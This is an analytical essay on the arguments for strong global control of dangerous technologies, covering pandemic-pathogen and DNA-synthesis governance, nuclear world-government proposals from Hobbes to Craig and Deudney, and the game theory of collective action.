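# Global Control of Dangerous Technologies: The General Arguments and Their Application to AI

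## What an argument for global control has to show

Advocates of global control of dangerous technologies argue that ordinary law, deterrence and voluntary agreements between countries cannot contain certain inventions, or the people and governments able to use them, so the world needs controls strong enough to reach everyone. Scientists and philosophers made this argument about nuclear weapons in the 1940s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a general form in 2019, and several writers now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence. Proposals range from inspecting factories to establishing a world government, and the arguments for them often leave some steps unstated.

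Suppose any trained biologist could make a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might each be able to start a pandemic alone, though he added that nobody yet knew of a virus that would credibly do it. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers a pathogen so lethal that a single malicious release could kill billions. In that case, he writes, every state would have to monitor and control its citizens continuously, or find some other safeguard that almost never fails, and the rest of the world could not tolerate even one exception. A schoolteacher who has never entered a laboratory might then be monitored as closely as a virologist. An argument for global control has to show what would have to be true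 for the pathogen to justify that.

### The five premises

Five things, at least:

1. Danger: the technology can cause a catastrophe.
2. Unregulability: existing means will not prevent it.
3. Necessity: no measure weaker than strong global control will do.
4. Feasibility: the world can build such control in time, and it would work.
5. Proportionality: the control costs less, and endangers less, than what it prevents.

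If all five hold, the world should adopt strong control, meaning measures that bind every relevant actor worldwide and rely on intrusive monitoring, sanctions or force.

Unregulability and necessity are easy to confuse. Unregulability means that the instruments governments already use on people and firms would not be enough. Necessity is the stronger claim that no new measure short of strong control would be enough either, including measures that regulate nobody. Esvelt proposes several of these for the pathogen, among them better respirators for essential workers and overhead lights that kill germs in the air. If they worked well enough, the case for watching everyone would fail even if the danger were real and the law could not reach the culprits.

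Global control is feasible only if it can be put in place in time to prevent the harm. According to a 2019 Carnegie Endowment paper, governments took almost a quarter of a century to devise global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the export regime for missiles arrived almost fifty years after the first long-range rockets. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon, which might leave hours or days to react. He infers that the control system would have to exist beforehand. Building it in advance would help with timing but make proportionality harder to show, because people would have to accept the system's burdens before they could see the danger it was for.

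Danger, unregulability and necessity together give a reason for strong control, but other considerations can outweigh it. Philosophers call this a pro tanto reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that you have reason to tell because it is funny, and reason not to tell because it will embarrass someone. If the embarrassment weighs more, you ought not to tell the joke, even though it is funny. Whether anyone should act on the reason for strong control depends on feasibility and proportionality.

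Bostrom claims only a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the serious drawbacks he lists. These include despots better protected from rebellion and a world government that, once captured by a pernicious ideology, might never allow an alternative. He also says the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability of his hypothesis that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Readers sometimes miss this, as when the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* attributes to him the view that even a small credence in the hypothesis requires the surveillance of everyone on earth. A commenter on the essay objected that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if the billion-killing pathogen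 exists. The commenter is right about the text, though Bostrom's language in that passage is strong enough to explain the essay's mistake.

The premises also have to be true together. If each of the five has a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. An advocate can partly answer this by accounting for doubts about the danger when weighing the burdens of control against the harm it would prevent. A one-in-ten chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 100 million lives, which could justify very burdensome controls. Doubts about feasibility are harder to answer, because a system of control that fails to stop the catastrophe still imposes its burdens.

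### What "unregulable" means

A danger is unregulable when existing law, monitoring, deterrence and voluntary agreement cannot keep it below an acceptable level. That level depends on how much harm a single failure does. Bostrom points out that even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, yet nobody concludes that murder is beyond regulation, since societies survive the murders that still occur. A control that stops 99 of every 100 attempts would work very well against burglary but not against the release of a lethal pandemic virus, because one release would do far more harm than one burglary.

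The word "cannot" in the definition is also a stronger claim than "does not at present". In the 1990s many commentators held that the internet was ungovernable by nature. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2006), in *Code 2.0*, called this mistake "is-ism", confusing how a thing is with how it must be. His example was a pair of university networks that gave access to the same internet. At Chicago anyone could plug a computer into the wall and go online anonymously. At Harvard's law school the user had to register the machine first, and the university could trace what it did. A regulator could not easily learn who was acting on the Chicago network, where they were or what they were sending, and so could not enforce rules about any of it. Harvard had added a layer that supplied much of this information, so whether behaviour could be regulated depended on a choice of design.

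Something similar is happening with benchtop DNA synthesisers, which print DNA in the user's own laboratory and so bypass any check a commercial supplier might make. A US policy of 5 November 2026 will require these machines to refuse any job that a government-tested screening program has not authorised, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). The machines looked impossible to regulate because they were out of sight, but they can be partly regulated through their own software. Anyone who claims that a technology cannot be regulated therefore has to show that the danger would remain even after this sort of redesign and better enforcement of existing laws.

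Deterrence can fail because some actors don't mind being caught. Bostrom argues that a small "apocalyptic residual" of people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Esvelt groups those who might take an interest in pandemic agents by how they respond to deterrence. Powerful nations and rogue states, fewer than 25 in all, respond to it. Extremists who want leverage over others respond somewhat, and zealots who want mass death do not respond at all. He estimates that each of these last two groups contains more than a thousand people, which can only be a rough guess. Other actors would fear punishment but live where nobody will punish them. Bostrom compares a country that declines to adopt the necessary safeguards to a failed state that shelters pirates.

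In other cases the technology itself is hard to control. Its ingredients may be so common that no government could restrict access to them. Outsiders may be unable to tell its dangerous use from its ordinary use. Or it may consist of information, such as a genetic sequence or a computer file, which nobody can take back once enough people have copies.

The two problems call for different remedies, and either one alone is often manageable. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, both sought nuclear weapons, and both were unlikely to be deterred. But a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and as far as anyone knows only states have ever possessed one. Anybody can buy petrol and matches, by contrast, but arson stays at a level that cities can live with because few people want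 to commit it and most of those fear prison. The pathogen is alarming because it might combine undeterrable people with a technology that nobody can keep from them.

### One state, ordinary means, any means

The claim that a technology "cannot be regulated" can mean that no single state can regulate it, that states cannot regulate it by ordinary means even when they act together, or that nobody can regulate it by any means. DNA synthesis shows how much these claims differ.

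There is good evidence that one state cannot control a dangerous technology alone. The new US policy binds only laboratories that take federal research money, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens is done without it. Coverage is even less consistent abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* divides jurisdictions into those with formal screening rules, those with guidance or voluntary standards, and those with neither. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* finds no binding global standard that makes every provider check its orders and customers in the same way, so a customer refused by one company may find another that does not check.

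This evidence concerned rules limited to one country or one grant programme, so it does not show that regulation cannot stop the spread of dangerous DNA, or that only a global authority can. Two bills before the US Congress could extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants legislators to merge them into a law covering every company that sells to American or foreign customers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening to other countries through commercial incentives, without a treaty. This may not be enough. *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that enforcement is not keeping up as the technical barriers fall. But money and legislation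 can reduce a shortage of enforcement, so anyone who claims that ordinary means are hopeless has to show that they would fail even with better laws and more funding.

If no means can control a technology, strong global control cannot control it either, and the feasibility premise is false. The argument therefore has to show that ordinary means of control fail and extraordinary ones succeed. Writers who use "unregulable" to mean both that one state cannot control a technology and that nothing can are able to draw their evidence from the first claim and their urgency from the second, without ever showing that the technology meets this condition.

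### Degrees of control

"Control" covers an equally wide range of measures. The table ranks six of them roughly by how much power they create and over how many people. For each, it lists what a defender must show in addition to the case for the measure above it.

| Measure | How it works | What its defender must also show |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A state lets only approved people or firms do certain work or hold certain materials | Open access is too dangerous |
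| Export controls | Supplier countries refuse sales to buyers they distrust | Foreign buyers could do the harm, and few countries hold the supply |
| Treaty with inspections | States accept a common rule and admit inspectors to check it | Supplier countries cannot contain the danger alone, and inspectors could detect cheating |
| Universal surveillance | Every state monitors its whole population and intercepts forbidden acts | The dangerous act needs no site that an inspector could find |
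| Dominant power | One state or coalition can impose the rules on all others | Some state will refuse, and pressure short of domination will not move it |
| World state | A single authority makes and enforces law over all countries | Emergency rule by the strongest is not enough, or is itself unacceptable |

Licensing and export controls fall short of strong control. A treaty with inspections qualifies only if it binds every relevant country and has serious penalties behind it.

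Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, argued that complete bans on biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI would never pass because these technologies are too useful, and that self-regulation by scientists, companies or single nations would be inadequate. He concluded that international agencies must have the power to verify compliance and that violators must face real sanctions. His evidence came from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing. (Hughes writes that the United States left that convention in 2001, but the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol and remained a member.) This is a fair argument for inspections over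 promises, but it does not support monitoring private citizens, because the violator was a government with large laboratories of the kind that inspectors visit.

Surveillance of individuals and power over states also address different problems, so someone can support one measure in the ranking without supporting those below it. To keep governments from striking first with nuclear weapons, Bostrom proposes disarmament under inspection, and he thinks better domestic surveillance could even make matters worse. A treaty among governments helps against a lone biologist only to the extent that each government can see what its own citizens are doing.

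His claim that far stronger policing and far stronger global governance are both necessary applies only to a *general* ability to survive whatever dangerous invention turns up. For a particular field, he recommends starting with something smaller, such as background checks in certain laboratories, or a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. He warns that such protection is partial and perhaps temporary. Esvelt, who also believes that some attackers cannot be deterred, likewise proposes targeted measures. He wants a treaty against experiments that would identify pandemic viruses, liability for catastrophic accidents, and universal DNA screening, which he expects to cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. The two agree on much of the danger, but a targeted programme, unlike a general one, depends on the world being able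 to name the dangerous technologies in advance.

Even the general argument does not go as far as the last row of the table. Bostrom writes that his hypothesis would in theory be satisfied if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls a country or coalition much stronger than the rest of the world combined a de facto world government, and distinguishes it from one that the major powers create by agreement, possibly with a written constitution. Either might prevent the same catastrophe. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines its subject as all humankind under one common political authority, and a power that overrides other countries in a crisis may let them govern themselves the rest of the time. Justifying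 a permanent authority over all of them takes a further argument about who has the right to rule and whether separate states can ever keep the peace.

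## From Hobbes to nuclear weapons: the case for a world state

The classic argument that separate parties cannot keep the peace comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who did not think it called for a world state. In *Leviathan* (1651) he asked how people would live without a government. He considered them equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help from others. Even someone who wanted only to keep what he had would have reason to attack first, because a neighbour might attack him if he waited. Promises would not help, since whoever kept his promise first could not be sure that the other would do the same. Few people would plant crops, because they could not count on harvesting them. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to submit to a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace.

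The argument for a world state puts countries in the place of these people, which is known as the domestic analogy. Governments have no common power over them, so they too have reason to fear one another, to arm, and sometimes to strike first. Hobbes agreed, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the results were less miserable because states "uphold the Industry of their Subjects". For example, a farmer still plants his field even if his king has a hostile neighbour. Hobbes also thought leagues between states could be useful for as long as they lasted.

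In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre went further, proposing that the princes of Europe form a permanent congress to settle their disputes and jointly make war on any prince who defied it. Rousseau found the plan perfectly rational but did not expect anyone to adopt it. He wrote that rulers would never agree to it freely, and that the revolution needed to impose it might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages. In terms of the five-premise argument, he doubted the feasibility and proportionality premises.

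*Continuity of Political Philosophy* quotes another reason for leaving states as they are, from the philosopher David Gauthier. He wrote that anarchy among states is tolerable because it lacks the equality of Hobbes's state of nature. In Hobbes's time, a great power could destroy a small one, but not the reverse. Now a small country with a few nuclear missiles can destroy a superpower's largest cities, and a farmer downwind of a nuclear war may have no harvest. Nuclear weapons therefore weakened both reasons for not applying Hobbes's argument to states.

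### "One world or none"

Some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb were among the first to say so. In 1946 the new Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others. The book warned that other countries would soon learn to make the bomb, and that no defence could reliably keep it out of a city. Countries would therefore have to place the bomb under some common authority or expect to be attacked with it.

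Einstein and Oppenheimer disagreed about how much authority countries should give up. Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and commit their military strength to it. He admitted that he feared its tyranny, but he feared another war more. Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, wanted countries to give up their sovereignty over atomic energy and keep the rest, at least at first.

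The philosopher Bertrand Russell held that only a world government with "a monopoly of all the more serious weapons of war" could secure peace. *Russell's View of Life Without World Government* notes the tension between this view and his domestic politics, where he preferred to err on the side of anarchy rather than tyranny. He thought world government no more fantastic than national government had been in the Middle Ages. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued in speeches and articles for threatening the Soviet Union until it renounced nuclear weapons, but he later retreated from this position. As his proposal showed, if a world state has to include every power and one refuses, its founders must either give up or risk the war they meant to prevent.

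The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, calls the wider school of thought nuclear one-worldism. Its members hold that nuclear weapons have changed the human situation so much that survival requires an equally large change in world political order, though many reject a world state. Deudney finds that this outlook dominated the debate from 1945 to about 1960, partly because many people expected a nuclear war soon. It lost ground while the arsenals were growing fastest.

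### The plans of 1946

Early in 1946 a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson, with a panel of advisers led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, drew up a scheme for the US government. Oppenheimer was its chief scientific author. The same uranium and plants can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors visiting a nationally owned plant would have to judge what its owners intended. The committee therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material, while countries kept only safer work under licence. A secret enrichment plant would then be a violation whatever its purpose, and inspectors would not have to judge intent. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would gain no decisive lead and the others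 would have time to respond.

The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own atomic work while the United States still held its bombs. Campbell Craig, a scholar of international relations at Cardiff University, judges in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that Stalin would never have accepted this. Craig adds that President Truman also found it too risky, especially after news of Soviet atomic spying broke in February 1946. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff held that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not enough.

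Truman then asked the financier Bernard Baruch to prepare a version for the United Nations. Baruch's plan, presented in June 1946, kept the international authority but changed the terms. The United States would hand over no materials or information until a full inspection system was working. Any country caught with an atomic project would face immediate punishment through the UN Security Council, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect a violator. American officials knew that the Soviet Union already had such a project, and Stalin knew that they knew. Craig argues that by signing, Stalin would have invited action against his own country that he could not block.

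Soviet diplomats proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and agree on inspections afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on the American plan in December 1946, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

Craig concludes that neither country would have disarmed under anything weaker than an authoritative world government. The history supports this for the United States but not for the Soviet Union. American officials wanted a guarantee that no loose agency could give. Stalin, however, objected above all to who would run the authority, so making it stronger would have made matters worse for him. In 1946 only the United States could have supplied the inspectors and the armed forces to deal with a violator. Removing the veto made enforcement more credible,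 but it also made the plan less likely to be accepted, because a country that expects to be outvoted has more to fear from an effective authority than from a weak one.

### Kavka's Nuclear World Government Argument

The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave this reasoning a name four decades later. Kavka (1987), in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government*, used "Nuclear World Government Argument" for the claim that, once states have nuclear weapons, an international version of Hobbes's reasoning proves the need for a world government. Hobbes had said that people need a sovereign for two things, security from each other's attacks and the prosperity that comes from cooperation. With states in the place of people, the argument needs these premises:

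1. Parties with no common power over them have reason to fear one another, and so to arm and sometimes to strike first.
2. States have no common power over them.
3. War between nuclear-armed states would be a disaster for all of them.
4. Only a power able to make and enforce law over every state can remove the danger.
5. Life under that power would be better than life with the danger.

If all five premises are true, states have good reason to create a world government. The first two explain why the danger cannot be regulated. The third corresponds to danger in the general argument, the fourth to necessity and the fifth to proportionality. No premise covers feasibility, which Hobbes could leave out because governments already existed, whereas a world state never has.

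Kavka did not accept the conclusion. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, published the same year, he criticised four alternatives to deterrence: unilateral disarmament, world government, missile defence and nuclear coercion. He thought world government plainly unrealistic. He favoured mutual nuclear disarmament in the long run, and would tolerate deterrence in the meantime if governments were seriously pursuing disarmament. His view counts against the feasibility of a world state and also against the fourth premise, because rivals who could disarm by agreement would not need a sovereign to disarm them.

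The first premise depends on how closely states resemble Hobbes's individuals. Even the strongest person has to sleep and is helpless for several hours a night, while a state can keep watch in shifts. Missiles have reduced this advantage, since they can cross the world in under an hour and leave a government only minutes to decide what its radar operators have seen. A more important difference is that a state with missile submarines at sea can retaliate even after an enemy has destroyed its capital. Hobbes's individuals had reason to strike first because the dead can't strike back, so a successful first blow ended the contest. Between two states that can both retaliate, striking first is suicidal, so the fear that led Hobbes's individuals to attack gives each state a reason to hold back.

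This kind of deterrence requires forces that can survive an attack, which some countries with small arsenals may lack. In a crisis between two such countries, each might fear losing its weapons unless it used them, and Hobbes's reasoning would apply almost unchanged. The equality that Gauthier found missing has returned only among the few states with nuclear weapons, and only partly.

The misery also differs in kind. Hobbes's people were wretched every day because constant fear stopped them from farming, building or trading. People in nuclear-armed countries have mostly gone on doing all three. They face a chance of catastrophe, perhaps a small one in any year, and a small chance might not justify giving up self-government in the way that certain misery would. Someone defending the fifth premise would have to estimate that chance and compare it with the risks of living under a world state.

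War is one of those risks. A world state that held all the nuclear weapons would have to keep them in particular regions, under officers who came from particular regions, and those officers might take sides if the state broke apart. Kant feared that the laws of a universal monarchy would lose their force as its territory grew, until despotism collapsed into anarchy. Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, knew that a sovereign could fall. If the state destroyed its whole arsenal, a civil war could not turn nuclear straight away, but the state would have only conventional forces to stop a rebel province from building a bomb.

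### Craig's world state and Deudney's republic

The debate continued despite Kavka's opposition. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Craig wrote that world government was returning to the mainstream of scholarship on international relations. Sætra revived the argument for it from Hobbes in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022). But much of the recent dispute has been between Craig and Deudney, who agree that nuclear weapons and a world of fully sovereign states cannot safely coexist.

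Craig wants what he calls a Weberian world state, after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate force. It would take possession of every nuclear weapon and be strong enough to stop anyone from building more, but it could be fairly weak in other respects. Without the monopoly, Craig argues, it could not make a nuclear power obey its laws, and would eventually have to back down or fight.

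Deudney objects that governments, too, kill people in large numbers, and that nobody could escape a world state that turned on its citizens. He also thinks such a state is unnecessary. States acquired armies and powerful executives largely to deal with foreign enemies. A government of the whole planet would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could design it without either. He proposes a union in which institutions and countries restrain one another, on the model of a federal republic, with no one at the top. Its main work would be deep arms control. Governments would dismantle nearly all nuclear weapons and lengthen the time between deciding to use one and using it. Deudney would like a ban on ballistic missiles to get more attention, since past treaties mostly regulated delivery vehicles rather than warheads.

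In reply, Craig first asks who would run this union. He argues that only the United States could lead the creation of such a liberal order, so Russia and China would see it as American rule and refuse to join, as Stalin did. He takes it as obvious that the United States would not disarm under an agency dominated by Russian and Chinese officials. A union without Russia and China would have enemies, so it would need an army and a foreign policy, and Deudney would no longer have his reason for expecting it to do without a powerful executive.

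This is a good objection to Deudney, but it also applies to Craig's own proposal. Craig accepts that states will reject an authority that one of them dominates, so he concludes that the great powers must build the world state by compromise. But he has also argued that none of them will disarm without an ironclad guarantee that the others have done the same. A world state could offer that guarantee only after the great powers had given it their weapons, which they will not do without the guarantee. The realist scholar Hans Morgenthau reached a similar impasse around 1960. He had come to believe that only a world state could permanently remove the nuclear danger, but also that the superpowers would have to settle their struggle for power before they could disarm. Once they had settled it, they would have much less need of a world state.

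Much of the disagreement is about whether a few hidden bombs would be decisive. Craig believes they would be. Because warheads are small and easy to conceal, he thinks only a state with intrusive powers everywhere could rule out cheating. Deudney draws on the writer Jonathan Schell, who argued that deterrence would survive abolition. If every country kept the knowledge and factories to rebuild its weapons quickly, a cheat would soon face nuclear-armed opponents again and would have gained little. Craig's argument is stronger for the first weeks after a cheat reveals its bombs, when it could threaten the cities of countries that had no means of retaliating. Schell's answer was to let countries keep defences against nuclear attack, and the strength of that answer depends on how well the defences would work.

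The historical record does not settle the matter. Deudney points to states that gave up nuclear weapons and to treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union that greatly reduced their arsenals. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990 without a world state, but it faced no nuclear-armed rival. The superpowers kept enough warheads to destroy each other, so their treaties do not show whether rivals would disarm completely. Craig notes that nobody has built the powerful arms control institutions Deudney hopes for. Deudney blames governments for abandoning a method that was working, and the United States did withdraw from several major agreements.

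The philosopher Francis Cheneval would transfer less power, placing only the governance of nuclear weapons above the state, much as Oppenheimer wanted. States would keep control of the rest of politics, including schools and taxes. But an agency that could disarm China against its will would need more force than China, which again raises Craig's question of who would command that force. Governments may also resist for reasons other than fear of cheating. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's Failure to Establish Existential Security*, argues that part of the obstacle is how nuclear powers understand their identity, and that change at home would have to accompany a move towards common security abroad.

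### Leaving the world state

Even a world state that every country had joined could lose members. The political theorist Luis Cabrera warned that uniting the world quickly for nuclear security might provoke secessionist wars, and so could do more harm than the danger it was meant to remove. Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, examines four responses to this problem. He finds that allowing free and peaceful secession solves it, but only by giving up the promise of quick protection from nuclear war. The other three at best contain the problem.

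Under James Yunker's proposal, any member could leave peacefully, and members would keep their own armed forces and even their nuclear weapons. This gives the world government little reason to fight secessionists, but it leaves the danger of nuclear war in place. Yunker hopes that trust will grow over the decades until nuclear war becomes almost unimaginable, which is little help to anyone who wants a world state because the danger is urgent.

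Amitai Etzioni would allow a Global Safety Authority to use lethal force against states that refuse to give up nuclear weapons, because he thinks the right to live outranks national sovereignty. Pavković extends this reasoning to a weak state that tries to leave the world state, but argues that even a morally justified attack on such a state could set off a nuclear exchange. Etzioni seems to have seen the practical difficulty, because he exempts Russia and the United States, which have the two largest arsenals, from forced disarmament.

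Schell's plan relies on a treaty instead of a world government, and the other countries' ability to rebuild their nuclear weapons is supposed to deter any country from breaking it. Pavković thinks this deterrent could fail when a country is about to lose a conventional war. A government facing occupation, such as a future Israeli one, might build and use nuclear weapons whatever its rivals threatened to do afterwards. Pavković argues that Deudney's union has the same weakness, since it would not remove the threat of conventional conquest either.

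The political scientist Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state is inevitable, would treat secession as a crime. He expects citizens to share a worldwide identity while keeping their national ones, so that few would want to leave and the police could handle those who tried. Pavković answers that people with a common identity can still quarrel, for instance over whether to keep patients on life support. If the quarrel stopped the world state from collecting taxes and the state sent in troops, the people under attack might fight back and eventually secede by force.

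The breakup of the Soviet Union shows that secession from a nuclear-armed state need not lead to nuclear war. When the union dissolved in 1991, it left thousands of warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and by the end of 1996 all three had sent theirs to Russia. But Moscow had largely let the republics go, and outside governments, which a world state would not have, helped arrange the transfer with money and security assurances.

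### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The influential international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz credited deterrence with keeping the peace between the great powers. He even thought a future with more nuclear states was promising. The website E-IR describes this view as surprising, because he had written in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". If he was right about deterrence, the fear of nuclear war does much of what Hobbes wanted a sovereign to do, and the fourth premise of the Nuclear World Government Argument is false.

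The absence of nuclear war so far supports him less than one might expect. Rival powers have both had the bomb for 77 years, since the Soviet test of 1949. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent in each of those years, independently of the others, the probability of getting through all 77 without one would be 0.99 to the 77th power, or about 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, the probability would be about 93 per cent, only about twice as high. Even at 3 per cent a year, it would be about 10 per cent. Yet the two lower rates imply very different risks over the next century. The chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 63 per cent at 1 per cent a year, and just under 10 per cent at 0.1 per cent.

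The peaceful years are therefore evidence against a very high risk, but they provide little evidence about whether the risk is acceptably low. They provide even less about the risk of a war that would kill everyone, since nobody would be alive to record it. Historians have instead studied the times when war nearly began. Deudney reports that evidence released in recent decades shows the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came much closer to the use of nuclear weapons than people had thought, and he says "dumb luck" played a central part in avoiding it. According to one crew member, the captain of a Soviet submarine that American warships were harassing wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.

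Such cases can support either side. A supporter of deterrence can say that Arkhipov's caution was just what the fear of nuclear war is supposed to produce, and a skeptic can reply that the Soviet navy might as easily have put a different officer on board. Near misses are most informative when investigators can tell which safeguards failed and how many remained. Deudney also cites accidents with the weapons and their control systems, which a leader's fear of retaliation does not prevent. This evidence gives good reason to doubt Waltz's confidence, but it does not provide a yearly probability to use in the calculation above.

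Craig makes a stronger claim, that sovereign states with nuclear arsenals can be expected to fight a nuclear war eventually. That follows if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level, because even a small risk becomes a near certainty over enough centuries. But a world state with nuclear weapons would run some yearly risk of civil war, and the same reasoning would apply. To show that a world state is necessary, its advocates would have to argue that its yearly risk would be lower by enough to outweigh the danger of the transition. Craig acknowledges that transforming the present order could make nuclear war more likely. Estimates of the risk among separate states rest on 77 years of ambiguous history, and no world state has ever existed from which to estimate its risk.

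## Collective action without a central enforcer

In a collective action problem, actors who each follow their own interest produce a result that is worse for all of them. The parties can sometimes solve such a problem with no authority above them, although the case for a world state assumes that they cannot restrain a danger they all share. Many farmers share irrigation canals without a policeman, and governments have almost completely phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Trust is enough when each party would cooperate if it were certain that the others would, but an enforcer is needed when each would still be tempted to defect.

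### Enforcement or confidence

Suppose two countries, A and B, are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. Each would most like to be the only one with it and least like to be the only one without it. Each would also prefer neither having it to both having it. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
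| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains a point by building whatever B does: 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B is in the same position, so both build and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story in which a prosecutor separately tempts two bank robbers to confess. Promises don't help, because each country does better by breaking its promise even if it is sure the other will keep its own. If someone reliably took more than one point from any country that built the weapon, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other country did, and Hobbes wanted a sovereign for much the same reason.

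Now suppose that each country would build the weapon only out of fear that the other might. The payoffs below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997).

| Assurance game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this game, neither country gains by cheating a partner that keeps the bargain, since cheating yields 3 and holding back yields 4. But a country that holds back alone gets nothing, so a nervous one may build anyway. Game theorists also call this the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to leave and chase a hare. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q to A on average, while building is always worth 3, so A should hold back if q is above 75 per cent. A therefore needs evidence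 that B is likely to hold back, but neither country has to be threatened with punishment.

A country can supply the evidence by going first. If it visibly gives up the weapon, the other country has good reason to follow in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has reason to take advantage. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither helps first because he expects nothing in return, and both lose their harvests. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each insisted that the other take the first risk, as if each believed that the other would rather have the bomb alone.

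Governments can sometimes change the payoffs. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does a country little harm, when exploiting others gains it little, and when defence has the advantage over attack. If good defences raised the payoff of a country that holds back alone from 0 to 2 in the assurance game, A would need to be only 50 per cent confident that B would hold back, instead of 75 per cent.

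### Weakest links

If each family on a low island maintains a stretch of the dyke around it, the sea will come in at the lowest point, however high the rest is. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) called goods of this kind "weakest-link" goods, where everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. Economists had usually assumed instead that contributions add up. He also described "best-shot" goods, where only the largest contribution counts, as when one laboratory's discovery serves the whole world.

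Weakest-link goods give people a good reason to do their share. A family that neglects its dyke floods itself along with its neighbours, and nobody else can make up for the neglect. In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods.

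The difficulty grows with the number of countries involved. Suppose A now plays the assurance game with ten other countries, and its own restraint is worthwhile only if all of them hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 97 per cent likely to hold back for A to be 75 per cent sure that they all will. With a hundred others, each must be about 99.7 per cent likely to do so. Uncertainty about how much effort is enough adds to the difficulty. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) found in the laboratory that this uncertainty particularly damaged weakest-link goods, because the other players could not compensate for one low contributor.

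This gives the strongest case for universal coverage. A climate treaty can leave out Monaco without much loss, but a campaign to eradicate a disease must include every country where the disease still circulates. The economist Scott Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, estimates that the global benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the costs, yet the campaign struggled to raise money, and some countries could not eliminate the disease without help. He concludes that success was not inevitable. His earlier model, in Barrett (2003), *Global Disease Eradication*, implies that eradication will generally require strong international institutions, even when its benefits to the world exceed its costs.

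Strong institutions need not be coercive, though. The World Health Organization had no army, and the last countries with smallpox mostly needed vaccine, money and trained staff. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. But no government wanted to keep smallpox circulating among its own people. A government that wants a dangerous technology is a different kind of weak link, and offers of help may not persuade it to give the technology up.

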